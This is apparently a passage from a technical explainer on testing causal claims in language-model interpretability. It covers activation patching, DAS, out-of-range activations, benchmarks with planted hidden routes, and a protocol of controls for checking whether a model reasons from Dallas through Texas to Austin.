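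The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. But rescaling also restores the output to 5 for the misleading direction in this network, so both directions then pass the test. The toy network cannot settle the dispute, because its output depends on only one direction and any patch along that direction transfers the whole answer.

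Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction, and they interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also warn that a large relative fall in the correct name's lead over the other name can mean very little. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half its lead disappears but the prediction stays the same. In the experiment with names, however, the lead was large, about 3.5 points on average. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components usually contribute to a prediction, so removing nearly half of the lead through one component is substantial.

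In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way only has to produce the other prompt's answer. They call for training on many examples and testing on different ones, as the experiment with names did.

The disagreement is partly about what to call the effect. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. But if only an intervention activates that structure, it does not explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin without the intervention.

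### Activations outside their normal range

The patched activation (0, 1) never occurs on an ordinary question. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often produce such activations, even when each part comes from a normal run. Suppose that in a different model, the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre.

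This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the unusual activation switches on part of the network that is normally off. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a neuron computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). Class A inputs have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The neuron outputs 0 for all four. A researcher who wants to turn B into A might add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the neuron's output rises to 0.5, and the network changes its answer to A, even though no natural example of A activates this neuron.

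Moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural A activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The neuron is then inactive again, and the answer no longer changes. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their usual range and repeating the intervention in several contexts, since a patch that looks harmless in one context can change the answer in another.

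### Hidden routes planted on purpose

It is hard to measure how well these checks work because nobody knows the true mechanism of a large model. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden routes to four open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes stayed inactive on all the test prompts unless an intervention pushed later layers outside their usual state. By switching a route off, the researchers could tell whether a successful intervention had depended on it. The tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" or between singular and plural verbs, were simpler than two-hop questions.

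They then scored several detectors by how often each ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range across models and tasks.

| Detector | Route drives neurons outside their range | Route keeps each neuron in its range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the patched activation from natural ones | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
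| Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Restore natural combinations of values, then clamp | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was a poor way to tell false successes from genuine ones, often worse than guessing. False successes were often closer to natural activations, perhaps because a hidden route lets a small change alter the decision. It was more useful to clamp the neurons after the intervention to the values they take on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and check whether the answer stayed the same. But this check was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

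Training a direction made the problem worse. On the pronoun task, when the hidden route pushed neurons outside their range, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on that route. In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, the penalty made false successes through these routes rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining successes on the pronoun task still relied on the hidden route.

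Results from unmodified models are more reassuring, with at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depending on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task depended on such neurons. These figures cover only one kind of hidden route, because the check detected at most 2.6% of the false successes that kept each neuron within its normal range.

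### Swaps that override the model

A swap can also succeed because the researcher amplified the new concept too much. If California is amplified far beyond its level in the Oakland question, the model may answer "Sacramento" just because the two words are associated, regardless of the prompt. Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much as 15. Liu and Chen tested this risk by training a direction on a clean model, then applying it at up to four times the normal strength in models with planted hidden routes. On the pronoun task in the two Pythia models, 39–63% of the successes depended mainly on the planted route when the direction pushed neurons outside their range.

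A researcher can reduce the risk by setting California to the level it naturally has in the Oakland question, then repeating the swap at several lower strengths. If the model uses California as an intermediate step, the score of "Sacramento" should rise noticeably by the time California reaches its natural level. If the score doesn't rise until California reaches five times that level, the swap is weak evidence about the normal computation. The swap should also not change unrelated answers.

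### When the mapping supplies the answer

To compare a network with a program by causal abstraction, a researcher needs a mapping between activations and the program's variables. DAS uses a linear mapping, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, but the general definition allows any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted mappings, any network can be matched to any algorithm under five assumptions:

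1. **The possible inputs are countable.** This holds for text, since anyone could in principle list all finite strings.
2. **Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.** The activation then identifies the exact question, including the city. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights if numbers have unlimited precision.
3. **At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.** There is always some activation that makes the network say "Sacramento".
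4. **The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the program's steps in order.** This is easy for a large network and a two-step program.
5. **The network solves the task.** Without any intervention, the network and the program already agree.

An invented example shows why these assumptions are enough. Assumption 2 lets a mapping translate the Dallas activation into the pair (Texas, Dallas) and the Oakland activation into (California, Oakland), even if the network never represents states. Replacing Texas with California in the first pair gives (California, Dallas), which no real question produces. The mapping can translate this pair back into any unused activation that leads to "Sacramento", and assumption 3 guarantees that activations leading to "Sacramento" exist. The intervention succeeds every time, but the mapping supplies the knowledge that Dallas is in Texas.

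In experiments, flexible mappings did even better than the theorem requires, reaching 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task with Pythia language models that had random weights and could not do the task. They also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to learn it. Over the course of training, accuracy with linear mappings followed the model's ability much more closely.

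The simplest remedy is to restrict the mapping to linear functions, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this. Some concepts may have a non-linear form, and even the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. The researchers also found that the flexible mapping no longer worked well when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn one from some cities that works on others.

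The test should use names that were absent from the data used to fit the mapping, because a mapping that has memorised each name could still succeed on new combinations of them. For the Dallas question, this means leaving out both the test cities and the test states. A further control is to fit the same mapping to a network with random weights. If it succeeds there, the mapping itself is supplying the answer, since that network has learned nothing.

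This objection applies less to the Texas swaps by Gurnee and colleagues, because the Jacobian lens is linear and they did not train its vectors to make the swaps succeed.

### Examples chosen after the results

Searching for the best layer, token and strength raises the risk of a false success, as it does with readouts and back-patching. If 20 independent settings each have a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Choosing the clearest prompts after running the experiment also raises this risk.

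The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of questions, test them once on another, and report every failure. A single run is also a poor basis for choosing between methods. When Liu and Chen repeated one configuration with the same code on a different graphics processor, several detector scores changed by up to 0.21. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for the field to make claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could disprove.

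### Controls that can support a chain

Adding a random vector of the same length as the swap tests whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer. This control is easy to pass because a random direction in a large space is almost unrelated to any concept. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03. Swapping Texas for Colorado is a harder test because the answer should change to "Denver" specifically. If a disturbance picked one of the other 49 capitals at random, it would match a prediction made in advance about once in 49 attempts, so eight matches in ten would be very hard to explain as luck.

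Agreement between methods is useful evidence if they don't share a source of error. Makelov and colleagues trained one residual stream direction only on the model's answers and derived a second, without using the answers, from the attention heads that read the name order. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78. But reading Texas with a lens vector and then swapping it along the same vector doesn't give fully independent evidence, because one badly chosen vector could distort both results.

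Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether information that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant affects the model's performance. It replaces each activation with one from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, then measures how much of the performance remains. If only the state matters after the first hop, the model should still answer "Austin" when a researcher replaces the activation that carries the state with one from the Houston question. Replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with ones from unrelated prompts should not change the answer either. A large drop in performance means that the hypothesis leaves out something the model uses.

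A direct association could also pass the Houston test, since Houston would lead to "Austin" too, so causal scrubbing needs to be paired with a swap that changes the expected answer. Unusual activations also remain a problem. Each replacement comes from a normal run, but the replacements may together form a combination that never occurs in one. Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that deliberately create such combinations.

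Researchers can test the methods themselves on networks with known mechanisms, made by converting a program directly into a transformer's weights or by training a network to follow a specified circuit. *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a wider set of tasks, mostly in ordinary language models whose full circuits are unknown. Supervised DAS did best at locating a program's variables, while the features of sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active parts, did no better than ordinary neurons. In Liu and Chen's later benchmark, DAS was also the method most susceptible to planted routes. The two results are compatible because a benchmark that scores whether an intervention produces the predicted answer gives the same score whichever route the intervention used.

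### A protocol for the Dallas question

Three explanations are worth comparing for how a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin": it goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, it associates Dallas directly with Austin, or it goes from Dallas to Austin through a group of large Texan cities. The first explanation has only two hops, so removing Texas from it without a replacement leaves the direct association.

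The researcher first checks that the model knows the single facts, then sets aside some states and wordings for the final test and uses the remaining questions to choose the layers, token positions and strength of the swap. To represent California, the researcher averages activations from questions that name no city, such as "The governor of the state that contains Yosemite is". To represent the group of Californian cities, the researcher uses lists of those cities that leave out Sacramento. The two representations will overlap, so the researcher removes the shared part. If almost nothing remains, the experiment cannot separate the two chains.

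The table gives the answer predicted if the model uses only one route. "Held" means the researcher keeps a representation at its value from the normal Dallas run in all later layers.

| Intervention | Through Texas | Direct association | Through the city group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas question: change the state to California, city group held | "Sacramento" | "Austin" | "Austin" |
| Dallas question: change the city group to Californian cities, state held | "Austin" | "Austin" | "Sacramento" |
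| Oakland question: state and city group both held | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | "Austin" |

If changing the state produces "Sacramento", the researcher should test whether the swap worked for the right reason.

| Check on the state swap | Expected answer | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Use a random direction of the same length | "Austin" | Any change of this size disrupts the model |
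| Ask "Dallas is a large city, and the capital of the state of Ohio is" | "Columbus" | The swap promotes "Sacramento" whatever the question |
| Ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas | "Los Angeles" | If "Sacramento", the California vector carries its capital |
| Clamp later neurons to their ranges on ordinary questions answered "Sacramento" | "Sacramento" | The swap used a route that is normally inactive |

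The chain through Texas loses support if the model still answers "Austin" after the state swap on most held-out questions. Before rejecting the chain, the researcher should confirm that Texas was strongly active and that copying a whole activation from the Yosemite question also fails. If the model answers "Sacramento" but the swap fails one of the checks, the result is not evidence for the chain.

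The most important test of the direct association is to run the Oakland question with both concepts held at their Dallas values. If the model answers "Austin", that is evidence against a direct route as the main source of the answer, though a weaker one could still contribute. If the model still answers "Austin" after we change the city group, that is evidence against the alternative chain, provided that the same change alters the answer to a question that clearly depends on the group, such as one asking for another large city near those in a list.

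A model that uses several routes may not match any column. Suppose the state swap produces "Sacramento" and passes every check, but the Oakland question, with both concepts held, also produces "Sacramento". The model most likely uses both a direct route and a chain through Texas, because the first result counts against a purely direct route and the second against a chain that works only through Texas. The differences between the scores of "Austin" and "Sacramento" would then be more informative than the top answers. If all three results match the direct column, they count against both named chains, but an intermediate concept that nobody has thought of could still link Dallas to Austin.
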